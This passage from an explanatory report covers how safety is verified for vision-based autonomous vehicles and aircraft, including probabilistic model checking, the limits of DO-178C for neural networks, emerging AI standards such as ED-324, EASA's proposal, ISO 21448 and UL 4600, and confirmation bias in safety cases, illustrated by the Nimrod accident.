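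Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs.

The results apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The car's "camera" is simulated by adding a small random error to the true distance, without using a trained network. The sensor makers' guarantees are also assumptions. If the radar is less accurate than its maker promises, the proof for 35% of situations no longer applies, and the tool would not detect this because it does not run tests in those situations.

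### Checking the model against a new environment

Another 2025 method addresses the risk that a model built in one environment is wrong in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine probabilistic model checking with a statistical check of the model in three steps:

1. Engineers divide the possible positions and speeds into small tiles. In each tile they record how often the vision system makes errors of various sizes, and calculate a confidence interval for each rate. If it overestimates a distance in 30 of 100 images, for example, the true rate probably lies between 21% and 40%.
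2. A model checker assumes the worst rates that these intervals allow, and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the system meets its requirement.
3. Engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true rates there lie within the old intervals. If the system now overestimates the distance in 60 of 100 images, the old model almost certainly does not fit.

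The result gives two probabilities, for example a 70% chance that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 58% chance that the system succeeds. Wider intervals make the model more likely to fit a new environment, but they also include worse error rates, which lowers the success rate that the model checker can guarantee.

The method's third step is called validation because it compares the model with reality. This is narrower than validating a product, since it does not check whether the requirement is the right one.

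Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a point without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, although the agent succeeded in every simulated run in the original environment. For four new sets of data from that environment, the estimated probability that the model fitted was between 65% and 78%. For ten environments with a large added error, it was zero. The agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs there, below the guaranteed 58%, so the warning was justified.

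These were extreme cases. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors because they could not clearly classify them as matching the model or not, but engineers are more likely to overlook these small shifts. The reported probabilities are also medians over all the tiles, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them, and a car could have its accident in one of those tiles.

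A second test used a trained vision network that estimates the position of a car on a hill. The model checker guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two starting points, but at both the car was already close to its goal and moving at or near top speed. Both test systems have only two state variables. Peper and colleagues say the main limitation is scalability, because the models grow large and take a long time to check.

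### Why aviation's software rules fit badly

Regulators' existing rules for judging such evidence assume that people wrote the software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace code to the requirements it implements. For critical software, they must also show that tests based on those requirements run all of the code. If some code never runs during these tests, either a requirement is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

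Neither requirements tracing nor code coverage works as a check on a trained network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, points out that a network's layers and parameters do not represent design choices that engineers could trace to specific requirements. No requirement explains why a parameter is 0.37 rather than 0.38. Full code coverage is too easy to achieve, because a network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and a single image may run nearly all of it.

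Tests can run every line of a neural network's code and still miss unwanted behaviour. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance network from Boeing that engineers examined with a neural network verifier. They found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which full code coverage would not have revealed.

Cofer suggests starting with two easier groups of systems. If a network's failure would have only minor effects, regulators could accept it based mainly on tests. If a network has only a few measured inputs, such as one that measures fuel, engineers may be able to show it has no unintended behaviour, even when its task is critical. A camera network that helps land an aircraft belongs to neither group.

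### What the new rules require

The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to close this gap. Its first document, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a supplement on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

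According to an early outline in Cofer's slides, the standard replaces the link from requirements to code with a longer series of steps. Engineers use the requirements to define the operating conditions, then use those conditions to decide what data they need. After training, they check how the network handles new inputs, small disturbances and inputs near the edge of its operating conditions. Finally, they show that the software on the aircraft preserves the properties of the trained network.

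The European Union's aviation regulator is also writing rules, and it published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain, that its data are representative, and that someone monitors it after release. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people need training and a workable way to take over.

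EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

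Carmakers already have several published standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera network that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data, training and monitoring for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, first drafted under Phil Koopman's lead, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous vehicle.

The EU AI Act, which covers many industries, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to check that a system meets its requirements before they sell it, and to monitor it afterwards. For many of these systems, providers can do the first check themselves. The Act applies to aircraft and cars mainly through their own safety rules, and EASA wrote its proposal in response to it.

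| Rules | What they mainly require | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A development process with evidence at each step | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's AI rules | Evidence in proportion to the risk, with human oversight | Proposal, second part to follow |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards that occur without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety work specific to AI, from data to monitoring | Published in 2024 |
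| UL 4600 | A safety case and an independent assessment | First published in 2020 |
| EU AI Act | Checks before sale and monitoring after it | In force since August 2024, applies in phases |

Under the original text of the AI Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that a further set of rules applies from 2 December 2026.

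These rules differ mainly in how much they leave to the manufacturer. The aviation standard describes the steps of development, while UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. ISO 21448 also lets the manufacturer justify its own limit for acceptable risk. This flexibility is useful while methods are changing quickly, but two carmakers can both follow a standard and accept different levels of risk. None of the rules requires a formal proof that a camera network recognises pedestrians.

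### Two professions with different habits

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why the evidence is often missing. Machine learning researchers usually start with an existing dataset, train a model on it and measure its accuracy. Safety engineers begin with the hazards and operating conditions, and would first specify what data they need. The report concludes that using learned components safely in physical systems requires "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both fields.

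Average accuracy does not measure how much harm each error does. A detector that misses 1% of objects has an accuracy of 99%, whether the missed objects are all traffic cones or all children. The National Academies therefore recommend datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers could then train a model to reduce risk, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, and test it with different mixtures of scenarios.

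The report also distinguishes between evaluating a learned model and evaluating the whole system where people use it. It found little guidance on the second in research, standards or engineering practice. For the braking car, engineers can easily find methods for measuring how many pedestrians a network detects in photographs, but far fewer for measuring how a change in the network affects the car on a wet street a year after its release.

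The report is a research agenda, so it identifies ten gaps but does not show that filling them would make systems safer. It also does not cover cybersecurity or the role of people. A safety case must account for people, such as the remote worker whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually know what conclusion they want. A company that has spent years developing a car will look for evidence that the car is safe, and may give less attention to evidence that it is not. Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 27 versions of a program, has argued that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias, and recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

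In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption and missed the danger that caused the fire.

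One remedy is to list reasons each claim might be false, which safety engineers call "defeaters", and require an answer to each. For the claim that the car's detector reports people in time, the list might include that all the dummies were adult-sized, that the tests took place in daylight, or that engineers repeated a test after a miss and recorded only the second result. Companies can also set their pass marks before testing, as they do in change control plans for medical devices, and publish every result.

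Independent review is another remedy. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether the evidence in a safety case is authentic and whether safety measures still work over time. Software can do part of the checking. ScenicProver, for example, rejects invalid proofs. But the people writing the safety case still choose the claims, assumptions and simulated scenarios, so they can select the ones that favour their system.

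There is little direct evidence that these remedies prevent accidents. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Aviation accidents are also so rare that it would take many years to tell whether better safety cases had reduced them. Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find, much as SoundnessBench does for neural network verifiers.
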